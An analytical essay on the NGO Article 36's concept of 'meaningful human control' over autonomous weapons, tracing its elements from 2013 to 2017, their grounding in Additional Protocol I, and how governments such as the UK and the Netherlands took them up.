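# Article 36's key elements of meaningful human control over weapons, and what became of them

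## What did Article 36 mean by "meaningful human control"?

In the international debate about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" means the degree of control that people must keep over each attack for it to be acceptable. The British non-governmental organisation (NGO) Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, in a short paper on UK defence policy, and published a list of the elements of such control in 2016. Diplomats, campaigners and lawyers quickly adopted the phrase and have argued ever since about what it requires. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November appeal to governments from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), still uses the phrase in its headline.

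The NGO Article 36 takes its name from article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty rule that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Richard Moyes and a fellow campaigner founded the organisation after working together against cluster bombs. His co-founder told UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, that they could see no existing body free to take up any weapons issue that needed attention. In *Who we are*, the organisation claims a leading role for itself and its staff in the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons. It also helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Article 36, Moyes coordinated the coalition until 2024. The organisation's papers therefore mix what the law already requires with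 what the organisation would like it to require.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because its crew decides when to fire. Some weapons already in service come close to meeting this definition. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, mentions the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and needs no human approval for the particular target it strikes.

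States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. States agreed on one of these protocols, a ban on blinding lasers, before anyone had deployed such weapons. Expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2017. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the November 2026 conference extended the talks to 2028 without committing anyone to binding rules. An open phrase is attractive in such a forum because governments can welcome it before they agree on what it would require of them.

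### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires fighters to tell military targets from civilians (distinction), forbids excessive civilian harm (proportionality), and specifies what commanders must check before and during an attack (precautions). Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules, and Article 36's argument relies on three of its provisions.

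Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A bridge may qualify while a tank column is approaching and no longer qualify a few days later. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

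### A promise and a "small technical step"

On 26 March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, answered questions about autonomous weapons in the House of Lords. He assured the House that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control" (*Armed Forces*, 2013, in Hansard, the official record).

Two years earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence had issued Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human authorisation. It said this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system assessed the principles of IHL properly.

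Article 36's *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013, compared the promise with the doctrine note and called the resulting position confused. The criticism was fair, but the promise and the note were less at odds than the comparison suggested. The note's next paragraph said that software would find proportionality and distinction particularly hard, estimated that the necessary artificial intelligence was roughly five to fifteen years away, and said that the ministry had no intention of developing weapons that operated without human intervention. The note was also not settled policy. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review of the document for the Royal Air Force's journal, Shields explained that such notes do not go through the rigorous staffing that formal doctrine does and can serve as reference points for later debate. The ministry has since withdrawn the note.

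The problem was the wording more than any hidden plan. In the doctrine note, "autonomous" applied only to systems with a human level of situational understanding, which would "in effect, be self-aware". Anything that merely followed rules, however complex, was "automated". A government using that definition could permanently renounce autonomous weapons and still field a weapon that chose its own targets by sensor. Ministers set a lower threshold for autonomy. In a Commons debate in June 2013, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt accepted the definition of a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention (Hansard, 2013).

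"Human control" could be read just as loosely. Article 36 had noted in its April paper that a human would always set certain parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone was clearly not enough. Two months later the MP Paul Flynn asked Burt how fully autonomous weapons would differ from an existing naval weapon that worked entirely automatically once someone had set it up. Burt replied that, as he understood it, "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". He was talking about existing defences against incoming missiles. But if setting parameters is enough in general, a promise of human control excludes almost nothing, because someone always sets them. This exchange is probably the best short explanation of why Article 36 wanted the word "meaningful".

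Article 36 had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. The 2013 paper made that ban part of a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control, and gave a first short list of requirements: information, a positive action by an operator, and accountability. UNIDIR noted that talk of "human control" was older. A US directive of 2012 uses the phrase, and a group of experts had warned of the loss of human control in 2010. UNIDIR credits the full phrase to Article 36, which added the word "meaningful" and the object "over individual attacks". By 2014 UNIDIR had observed that people were already dropping the object. Control over a weapon, over its critical functions and over an attack are different things, and the legal argument works only for control over an attack.

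### Two premises

Article 36 gave a fuller statement in April 2016 in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for a CCW expert meeting in Geneva. The paper bases the requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

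The paper reports the first premise as an opinion, without arguing for it. The British government shared that opinion as a matter of policy, even while its doctrine writers thought such weapons could be lawful. The premise alone requires very little, since one human decision somewhere in the process would satisfy it.

The second premise is more consequential because it also applies to weapons that are not autonomous by the usual definition. In the button-pressing case a human starts every engagement, yet Article 36 still finds control lacking. A government therefore cannot meet the standard just by guaranteeing that a human authorises every shot, because the standard concerns what that person understands when doing so. This concern has persisted. In a published evidence session on AI in weapon systems, a member of a House of Lords committee raised people's tendency to over-rely on machine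 recommendations and admitted to sometimes following a satnav against their own doubts. That is only an anecdote, and how often weapon operators do the same is an empirical question that the premise does not answer.

Human control must therefore involve more than pressing a button. Article 36 calls the required level "meaningful" and acknowledges in the paper that the word does not specify what that level is.

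### The argument from individual attacks

The legal part of the 2016 paper starts with whom the law binds, quoting the jurist Marco Sassòli, who told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". Engineers can program a weapon to strike the heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but the weapon runs this process without applying the rule of distinction. The commander anticipates how the process will run and judges whether the attack is lawful.

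The rules then tie this judgement to individual attacks. Article 57 concerns people who plan or decide upon an attack, article 51 requires a specific objective, and under article 52 what counts as an objective depends on the circumstances at the time. Together, they require a person to judge this target in this situation. Article 36 infers that a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement and some means of acting on it, and may not set its own military objective. Writing the judgement into the software beforehand does not satisfy the rules, because it replaces the case-by-case decision they require.

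Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but it insists that an attack must have some boundary in space, time or concept. If commanders made legal judgements only at the level of grand strategy, they could approve a large operation on its expected overall results, even though it contained many actions that would each be unlawful.

Autonomy could stretch the boundary of what counts as one attack. A weapon might roam a district for two days and strike whatever fits its target profile, the sensor data it treats as the sign of a target. Its users would have a reason to call the whole outing one attack, since they would then make only one legal judgement, at launch. They could claim to have followed every rule, even though that judgement would have almost no substance. Article 36 fears that each wider reading of "attack" would make the next one easier.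 It also doubts that national weapon reviews are a sufficient safeguard, because reviewers would be applying tests that depend on the meaning of "attack", which the weapon itself would have loosened.

The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on how well the machines perform. The 2011 doctrine note had proposed treating the legal framework as "a list of capability requirements" beside the usual technical ones. On that view, one can answer each complaint about a machine's performance by building a better machine. If Article 36 is right, greater accuracy cannot make a machine one of the people article 57 addresses.

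But whoever launches the roaming weapon is also a person who plans and decides. Article 57 doesn't say how near in time or place to the strike that decision has to be, so the argument depends on how large one attack may be. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, without mentioning size. The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* calls this definition clear and concise but warns against ending the inquiry there. The ICRC's commentary, as summarised by the Case Matrix Network, a legal research service, treats an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. That favours Article 36, because a month-long hunt across a province is hard to describe that way. But the commentary gives no limit in hours or square kilometres, and a defender of the weapon could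 say that a six-hour patrol over one valley is limited too.

Article 36 concedes most of this. In 2013 it wrote that existing rules neither explicitly prohibit fully autonomous weapons nor explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack. In 2016 it denied that the law "straightforwardly implies a very narrow constraint" on what such weapons may do. Its example is a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of a group. If the vehicles sit in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows about, one judgement may cover them all. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider and wider area, the judgement at some point becomes unreasonable, but the law alone does not determine where. The argument shows that a limit must exist and that autonomy will push against it. States would have to make a new decision to fix that limit, and the paper's purpose was to ask them to do so.

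Some weapons already in service fire without a human judging each target. The UK Ministry of Defence defended the automatic mode of systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, arguing that a human has no time to respond. The analyst Paul Scharre, whom UNIDIR cites, objected that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control raised at the CCW in May 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so a concept that condemned all these weapons would have had little hope there. A concept that allows them must let limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates count as control, without a human decision for every target. Article 36 left room for this by applying its requirement to attacks rather than single strikes. The ministry similarly held in its doctrine that predictability falls as missions and surroundings grow more complex,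 and that whoever is legally responsible for a long mission in a complex scenario must supervise it throughout.

### Is the word too vague?

Most critics objected to the word "meaningful". UNIDIR, which was friendly to the concept, called the word inherently subjective, since people give different meanings to the same facts. People can endorse the phrase whether they think control means that an operator makes every critical decision or think that good design and reliable functioning can supply it, with no person involved in each decision to fire.

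Article 36 replied that such critics "miss the point", because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would also stay vague until someone specified what human control must include to meet the description. The NGO did give reasons for preferring "meaningful". It argued that "appropriate" suggests a standard that shifts with context, that "effective" and "sufficient" concern only outcomes, and that "meaningful" suggests human meaning while the others sound administrative. It added that state representatives might be anxious about a formula that states had not initiated.

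The reply succeeds as a point about adjectives. UNIDIR also defended the term by pointing out that IHL already relies on terms its treaties leave undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering". But if the word only stands in for content to come, the concept is only as useful as the content somebody eventually supplies. Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* records that the British government was calling it "an emergent concept" by late 2014. The Lords committee was still asking what it meant years later.

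In 2016, Article 36 proposed four key elements of meaningful human control, covering technology, information, judgement and intervention, and accountability. Each has what the group calls a test of "sufficiency", such as how predictable the weapon must be, how much the commander must know, or how soon someone must be able to step in. Article 36 leaves states to answer these questions.

Whether anyone has answered them depends on what counts as an answer. Here, an element is *assessable* if it has something to observe, a method of observing it and a pass mark, so that two reviewers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Under drink-driving law, for example, a laboratory test measures the alcohol in a driver's blood, and the result is compared with a legal limit. Without the limit, two officers could read the same result and disagree about whether the driver had broken the law.

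This is a demanding standard, and parts of IHL would fail it. Article 36 itself wrote in 2013 that there is no way to explain where the tipping point of proportionality lies, because finding it takes a moral judgement. An element of control might likewise be worth having even if no one can score it. But Article 36's own case against the UK is a reason to ask the stricter question. It argued that if the government thought human involvement was necessary for a weapon to pass its legal review, the government had to define that involvement, or else it was hard to see how the review could work. A reviewer has to approve or reject the weapon. The UK did not publish its reviews, so without an agreed measure outsiders could not tell whether the minister's promise had affected the result.

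## What conditions did Article 36 list, and how did they change?

The four elements of 2016 developed from three years of earlier drafts, and Article 36 kept adapting them afterwards. Its first list appeared in the April 2013 paper on British policy. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for CCW delegates, consisted largely of questions about how weapons recognise targets and how far they may travel. Article 36 revised the memo in May 2014.

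In April 2015, Article 36 brought a fold-out chart, *Killing by machine*, to a CCW meeting and left copies at the back of the room, according to its *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015). *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a joint memorandum by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, quotes a sentence by Article 36 on what human control covers and cites the chart as its source.

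Article 36 published its key elements in April 2016, together with *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), which covers the same ideas at greater length. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) applied the four elements to the legal review of new weapons.

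| Version | Contents | New in this version |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, April 2013 | Information for the operator and planners; a positive action to start the attack; accountability for the outcome | The first list |
| Article 36, November 2013 | Questions about "proxy indicators" of targets and about limits of space and time | Sensor-based targeting; area and duration |
| Article 36, May 2014 | The same questions, plus information on the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects | Users must be able to predict what the weapon will do |
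| *Killing by machine*, April 2015, in Human Rights Watch's quotation | Control over when, where and how people use weapons, against what or whom, and with what effects | The choice of target, named separately |
| Roff and Moyes, April 2016 | Technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for users about their aim, how the technology works and the setting in which they use it; "timely human action", with a chance to intervene in time; accountability "to a certain standard" | Technology as an element; intervention as a condition; accountability of organisations |
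| Article 36, April 2016 | The same four, but "timely human judgement and action" | The word "judgement" |
| Article 36, November 2017 | The four elements, with questions under each for weapon reviewers | A procedure in which to apply them |

### Targets, areas and hours

The April 2013 list requires a person to have information, start the attack and be accountable for it. The information must cover the weapon's effects, but the list sets no conditions for the weapon itself. Elsewhere in the same paper, Article 36 noted that some weapons already in use, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns, depend on a different kind of control. Defenders of these weapons call them lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and decides where, or for how long, the weapon runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on either point, but it included neither in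 its own list.

The November 2013 memo focused on these two points. Its main example is the sensor-fused shell. A commander picks a search area and fires, and the weapon's sensors search that area for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The weapon strikes the first match, and after launch the commander has no say in which object that is. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match too. It called the stored description a set of "proxy indicators", its early name for what later became the target profile. Human control over such a weapon depends on how the description is written and how tight the limits on area and time are.

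In the May 2014 revision, Article 36 added the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar returns with a target signature in its memory. Users can program it to start searching only at a given point or to accept targets only inside a designated box. These limits did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, which required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, so users got additional means of overseeing the final choice of target. Article 36 took this history from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The case suggests that an area limit on the same missile can be adequate in one war and inadequate in another. Article 36 also complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the target profiles of weapons already in use.

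In April 2015, Article 36 told the CCW meeting that a user has less control over a weapon's effects if the weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area or uses broader indicators, or if more people and objects nearby match those indicators. Unlike the 2013 list, these factors allow someone to rank two attacks that differ in one respect, but they don't establish how much control is enough. They also give no ranking when the factors conflict, as when one weapon searches a large stretch of open sea and another searches a few streets. Article 36 accepted in 2016 that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land.

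Article 36 never made area, duration and target profiles separate elements. In 2016 it placed all three under "accurate information", reasoning that a commander can foresee less as the area grows and the hours pass. But if limits on area and time matter mainly because they keep the commander informed, a government with better surveillance can argue for wider limits. Article 36 had warned against that argument in its November 2013 memo, noting that claims of more sophisticated sensors and programming might lead to weapons operating alone over ever wider areas for longer. The 2016 paper contains a partial answer, since a long operation is also a problem when the commander's own intentions change after launch, which no sensor in the field will detect.

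### The elements come from a general account of technology

Roff and Moyes started by asking what gives people control over technological processes of any kind, rather than from the laws of war. They wrote their paper under a grant from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2015 open letter by artificial intelligence researchers against autonomous weapons. They wrote that human control over technology is "enhanced if" the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, the user has accurate information, people can act and intervene in time, and someone is accountable. They then applied this to the use of force. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*, a summary of its 2016 papers, confirms that the key elements paper drew on this material.

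This origin explains the largest addition, the element of technology. In 2013 Article 36 had listed only what people must know, do and answer for. The new element also required the machine to respond in expected ways and be unlikely to fail. If it did fail, it had to avoid causing the outcomes people most want to avoid, which Roff and Moyes call "graceful degradation". The people who actually use the machine also had to be able to understand how it works, and Roff and Moyes add that the designer should have a real user in mind rather than an ideal one in a laboratory.

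The addition fits somewhat awkwardly with Article 36's legal argument, which was meant to hold however well machines perform, because predictability and reliability are matters of performance that engineers can improve. The element is easier to defend as a precondition for human control, since a person cannot control an erratic weapon, but a dependable one still needs a person to control it. Article 36 also wrote that predictability is more fundamentally a property of the interaction between a technology and its surroundings than of the technology alone. Predictability therefore appears in two elements, as a feature of the machine and as something the commander must work out from the context.

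The second addition was intervention after launch. Article 57 already refers to cancelling or suspending an attack, and the 2013 memo had mentioned intervention, but no earlier list had made it a condition. The two papers of April 2016 differ on it, although Moyes worked on both. Roff and Moyes wrote that there should be some feature for timely intervention in fast systems, and that "another system, process, or human" might do the intervening. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Article 36's own paper has no provision for machines to intervene on people's behalf, but it says only that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that runs for a longer period.

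Another difference is that Roff and Moyes list "timely human action", while Article 36 lists "timely human judgement and action". Article 36's web summary of the paper still omits "judgement", so the word was probably added late. It matters because the button-presser in Article 36's second premise acts in time but exercises no judgement.

Article 36's treatment of whether software can itself count as human control also varied. In November 2013 it asked how far programming could "operate as a form of 'human' control", and in May 2014 how far it could "augment or enable" such control. By April 2016 the organisation was rejecting the idea that anyone could program legal judgement into a machine. In the same month Roff and Moyes still listed the programming of "aspects of 'human control'" among matters open for negotiation. The two positions are compatible if those aspects do not include legal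 judgement, but neither paper makes that distinction.

Article 36 also widened accountability. In 2013 it covered those who assessed the information and executed the attack, and in 2016 it was extended to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information. This is an improvement, because a commander may act carefully on a bad map or a faulty sensor. But the wording became less definite. The 2013 version made particular people accountable "for the outcomes of the attack", while the heading in the 2016 overview is "accountability to a certain standard", and the paper does not name the standard. Roff and Moyes went slightly further and asked that sanctions be proportionate to the wrongdoing and the severity of the harm.

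### What dropped out

Two conditions from April 2013 are hard to find in the later papers. One was that "initiating the attack should require a positive action by a human operator". Neither 2016 paper uses the phrase "positive action", but both keep the idea in a changed form. Roff and Moyes require a human to "initiate the use of a particular technology" while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and Article 36 requires people to "choose to activate the technology".

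Starting an attack and activating a weapon are the same act when a crew fires a missile at a column it has just seen. They are separate acts when someone switches on a patrolling weapon at dawn and it strikes in the afternoon. Article 36 tried to address this with its rule that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. The old condition therefore depends on the boundary of "an attack", which Article 36 itself thought autonomy would stretch. The 2017 paper gives even less attention to the act of starting. Its questions under the heading of timely judgement and action concern only what people can do once the system is running, perhaps because Article 36 took it for granted that someone would switch it on.

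The other condition was that operators and planners have information on "why any specific object has been suggested as a target". The 2016 key elements have no equivalent. They require the commander to know what *types* of object the weapon will treat as targets, so a commander could know that it strikes vehicles with hot engines without knowing why it struck a particular vehicle. The nearest successor is in Roff and Moyes's account of transparency, which says users should be able, "if necessary", to interrogate a system about the reasoning behind its actions. But that is a design feature, and an operator could fire without using it.

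The change makes sense for weapons that find their own targets after launch. No specific target has been identified when the commander decides to launch, so nobody can give a reason for choosing it. The 2013 wording fits systems that propose a target to a person, who then decides. For those systems, the 2013 list is stricter than the longer, better-known 2016 list, which oddly omits the requirement that would keep a person from approving a target without knowing why it was proposed.

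Two smaller changes concerned the information required. In 2013, Article 36 said planners needed information on the "immediate and longer-term" effects of the weapon. The 2016 papers cover blast, fragmentation and the risk of civilian harm but omit "longer-term", which is surprising for an organisation whose founders had campaigned against cluster munitions. "Adequate" information also became "accurate" information. A commander can have accurate information but too little of it, though Article 36 dealt with quantity separately, through its tests of sufficiency.

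### Before, during and after the use of force

Roff and Moyes also divided control into three layers by time. *Ante bellum* control, before hostilities start, covers design, development, acquisition and training. *In bello* control covers the conduct of attacks, and *post bellum* control covers accountability when the earlier safeguards have failed.

The four elements fit this scheme only roughly, and Roff and Moyes claim only that different elements are more prominent at different times. Designers settle most of what makes a technology predictable, reliable and transparent, so that element belongs mainly to the first layer. But Roff and Moyes note that a weapon is predictable only in circumstances people understand, and conclude that it must come with guidance and constraints on where to use it. Information and timely action belong mainly to the attack itself, where a commander weighs what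 she expects the weapon to do against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Accountability comes afterwards, but it also has an effect earlier, because people who expect to answer for their actions behave differently.

Their argument about the first layer is mostly historical. They cite the pause in recombinant DNA research in the 1970s as evidence that scientists can restrain a technology early, but concede that weapon designers are unlikely to do the same on their own. They write that it may be unreasonable to expect responsible innovation unless someone outside the design process brings an expectation of human control to it. On accountability, they report Roff's proposal that commanders might answer for an autonomous weapon somewhat as handlers answer for the marine mammals navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train the animal properly is guilty of dereliction of duty. The comparison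 has the advantage of not treating the weapon as an agent that could itself break the law.

The Latin names fit poorly, because armies modify weapons during wars and an inquiry into a bad strike can begin before the war ends. The useful point is that people control a weapon at many moments and in many jobs. Roff later made this point more strongly in remarks for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describing the control that matters as "a set of processes and rules" rather than physical control of the weapon.

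A government could exploit that idea by claiming that careful design and sound strategy supply all the control anyone needs. Roff and Moyes ruled this out by giving the middle layer priority. They held that the other two layers need control because of concern about attacks, and that having a human only at the operational or strategic level does not satisfy the requirement. In their view, a person must exercise legal judgement at the tactical level, on each attack. Good work in one layer therefore cannot replace a missing decision in another. It is much less clear whether the same holds between the four elements.

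### Can strength in one element make up for weakness in another?

Article 36 closed its list with two sentences that are hard to reconcile. It wrote that all the areas "cumulatively contribute" to the extent of human control in a given use, then that each area has tests of sufficiency, which "would need to be met" for the overall extent to count as sufficient. The word "cumulatively" suggests that strength in one area can offset weakness in another, whereas tests that need to be met suggest that failing any one of them is decisive. Roff and Moyes combined both ideas in one sentence, which uses the phrase "cumulatively constituting" but also attaches "sufficient" to every element. They started from the idea that control is "enhanced" by each feature, which favours the first reading.

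Suppose a munition circles for six hours looking for one model of tank, which it recognises very reliably. Its crew knows the area well and its army keeps full records, but nobody can call it back. It may well pass if the conditions are combined into one score, but it fails if the ability to intervene is a separate requirement, however well it meets the others.

Article 36 can't quite have meant its conditions as fixed thresholds. Nobody can recall a sensor-fused shell after launch, yet the organisation discussed such shells as examples of how people exercise control through limits of area and time. It said only that systems operating for longer "may" need a capacity for intervention. The conditions are real, but how strict one is depends on the others. For example, how much intervention a weapon needs depends on how long it operates.

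In 2017 Article 36 wrote explicitly that some of the tests "might interact with each other", so that a weapon with broad target profiles might need tighter limits on area and time than one with narrow profiles. It added that reviewers may have to assess the tests together before reaching a conclusion. This permits some trade-offs, but the example stays within one element, since profiles, area and time all fall under information. Neither paper contains a case in which, say, excellent reliability makes up for weak accountability.

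Article 36 did not say which of its conditions could make up for weakness in others, but an answer follows fairly naturally from its other commitments. Predictable technology, narrow target profiles, small areas, short times and a means of recall all serve to keep what happens close to what the commander foresaw and intended, so more of one can reasonably make up for less of another. Technology cannot replace human judgement in this way, because if it could, a perfect weapon would need no human at all, and Article 36's first premise rules that out. Nor can it replace accountability, because a weapon that behaves exactly as expected does not make anyone answerable for its use.

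Accountability can improve the other conditions, since a commander who fears a trial will be more careful. That care has an effect only if the commander gets better information or decides not to launch, and the threat of a trial doesn't make an erratic weapon predictable.

How the list is read also affects how hard it would be to make it assessable. If the elements are separate hurdles, each needs a pass mark. If they add up to a running total, they need a common scale for weighing, for example, hours of flight against transparency, and Article 36 offered none. If they are hurdles that depend on one another, they need something like a schedule that sets the permitted area and time for each breadth of profile. Article 36 indicated the direction of that relationship but gave no quantities.

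### Questions for weapon reviewers

In its 2017 paper, Article 36 tried to give the list a place in a government procedure, the national weapon review, which it had earlier judged an insufficient safeguard. In April 2016, in a companion paper to the key elements, it had written that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process, that no international body oversaw the results, and that there was little evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. It had suggested that the CCW discuss reviews separately from autonomous weapons.

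By November 2017 Article 36 was proposing to join human control with weapons reviews. At the CCW, some states wanted a new duty of human control, while others argued that national reviews under existing law were enough. Article 36 presented the two as parts of one arrangement. A duty of human control needs a procedure in which officials apply it to actual weapons. Reviews test weapons against existing rules, so unless a rule requires human control, a reviewer has no specific basis for asking about it. Article 36's paper therefore turns each of the four elements into questions for reviewers, such as how specific the target profiles are or whether a commander can deactivate the system.

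The claim that reviewers lack a basis can be challenged. The Dutch government had argued a month earlier that meaningful human control already derives from existing law and practice, which would make a new duty unnecessary. Article 36 could not easily deny this outright, because it had itself argued that the structure of the law implies human judgement over each attack. It answered that a principle implicit in the law needs to be made explicit when new technology threatens the meaning of the terms that imply it. This answer is more persuasive if governments do read "attack" more and more broadly.

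Some of the paper's most practical advice is about when a review is due. The parts of an autonomous weapon may be on different platforms, so an armed drone that starts taking targeting instructions from a separate computer needs a review as part of a new system, even if the aircraft is unchanged. New software may also call for another review. Machine learning makes this harder, because the way the system analyses its surroundings may be unstable.

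The move to weapons reviews changed what was being assessed. In 2013 Article 36 had listed conditions that an attack must meet, but a reviewer often works years before any attack and can judge only whether a weapon *allows* people to control it. The paper's subtitle therefore refers to "the capacity for" meaningful human control. A weapon could pass such a review and a careless commander could still use it over too wide an area for too long. Article 36 had raised a version of this problem in 2015, when it asked what guidance a review should produce to ensure that forces use a weapon only as its designers intended. In 2017 it answered that reviewers must also examine the operational structures around a weapon, but this helps only if those structures stay the same in the field.

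Article 36 called the questions "initial examples" and the framework "preliminary", and wrote that they do not "indicate clear lines" between sufficient and insufficient control. It regarded this openness as an advantage, since nobody could know what future weapons would look like, and it left room for states to decide that some technologies never allow enough control. The framework gives a reviewer things to observe and sources of evidence, including design specifications and test data from realistic conditions, but the reviewer must still judge whether control is "sufficient".

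The organisation came closest to defining that word a few months later, in a 2018 statement to the UN talks. According to Article 36's *Drawing a line*, a commander must be able to understand the likely time and place of any actual use of force, "sufficient to make legal assessments and moral judgments". By that standard, a commander knows enough when they can answer the legal questions about the particular attack. The standard depends on what the knowledge is for, and two commanders could apply it honestly to the same facts and disagree.

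## Which governments took up the conditions, and which chose other terms?

Governments adopted Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" much sooner than its conditions. When states first met at the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons, in May 2014, the organisation had published only its short first list and its questions for delegates. Wareham (2014) summarised the meeting in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which she then coordinated. She lists ten countries among those that stressed the importance of meaningful human control, including Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland.

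Wareham's own country summaries support a shorter list. Austria, Germany and Norway used the phrase "meaningful human control" to state a position. Austria went furthest, arguing that weapons without such control contravene IHL and calling for a freeze on current programmes. Norway defined lethal autonomous weapons by the absence of meaningful human control, while admitting that some weapons already in service have little of it. Argentina, which is not among the ten, said it was of paramount importance to focus on the concept. But Croatia spoke only of "human control", and Switzerland asked what meaningful human control could consist of. The summaries for the UK do not mention human control. All the summaries are brief, so Wareham may have left out other uses of the phrase.

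In these summaries, no government that endorsed the phrase "meaningful human control" listed what it required. Some critics were more specific about their objections. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it would not accept a "vague" notion of control as a substitute for prohibiting machines that kill people. The United States objected that the phrase did not cover everything people do when they develop and use a weapon.

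### The Dutch version

The Netherlands did the most to work out what the phrase might require. In April 2015 its foreign and defence ministers put questions about autonomous weapons to two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs (the AIV) and one on public international law (the CAVV). The bodies answered that October in a joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They preferred "meaningful human control" to the alternatives "judgment" and "predictability", and they gave it three components:

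- people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to keep the use of force lawful;
- engineers design the weapon and test it in realistic conditions, and its users have proper training.

The advisers took these components from a 2015 primer on the concept that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They drew on Article 36 for a narrower point, citing its 2015 chart for the factors that reduce a user's control, such as longer operation and broader target parameters. They also borrowed its example of the school bus. This is a clear case of uptake, because an official advisory report credits Article 36 by name for part of its content.

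The Dutch components cover two of Article 36's later elements well. The advisers wanted weapons whose behaviour people can broadly foresee and later explain, and commanders who know the weapon's limits and surroundings. They gave accountability its own chapter and treated it as something human control makes possible. They also suggested fitting weapons with data recorders so that investigators could reconstruct an unlawful strike.

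The advisers left out one element, intervention after launch. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, had demanded a means of rapidly aborting every attack. The advisers replied that people have fired weapons without perfect awareness of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons made it possible to call off a projectile. They were willing to accept systems such as the Harpy, which nobody can stop once it is searching.

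The advisers' larger disagreement with Article 36 was about what people must control. Article 36 wanted control over each attack, while the advisers preferred to judge control over the whole targeting process, which they called "the wider loop". This process includes setting objectives, choosing a weapon, planning the mission and deciding to launch. On this view, a person is in the loop even if the weapon finds and strikes a target alone, because a person decided beforehand to use force and chose the type of target, the area and the duration.

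The wider loop excludes only a weapon that would handle everything from setting the military objective to choosing when and where to deploy itself, and the advisers could not see why any state would want one. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the same committee on robot arms, put the Dutch approach among the "overly permissive" attempts to define control. The criticism is right about the definition, but the advisers did add some restraint. They wrote that a long interval between activation and strike calls for more caution, and that commanders cannot excuse a bad outcome by calling it unforeseeable. They also expected that forces could use such weapons responsibly in only a limited number of situations.

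### A standard already in the law?

The advisers concluded that meaningful human control was "a standard deriving from existing legislation and practices", so states needed no new law. They recommended writing an interpretative guide and using the concept as a benchmark in weapon reviews. Two years later, Article 36 also proposed using the concept in weapon reviews, but it wanted the reviews to be based on a new legal obligation.

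The Dutch government repeated the advisers' sentence almost word for word in its October 2017 working paper for the GGE. Article 36 noted this when it asked states to make the implicit principle explicit. The Dutch position gives that request some support. Both Article 36 and the Dutch government found human control implied in existing law, but Article 36 took this to mean control over each attack, while the Dutch took it to mean control over a planning process. If two careful readers disagree that much about an implied rule, the law has not settled it. A guide like the one the Dutch proposed might have settled it without a treaty, but only if states had agreed on its contents.

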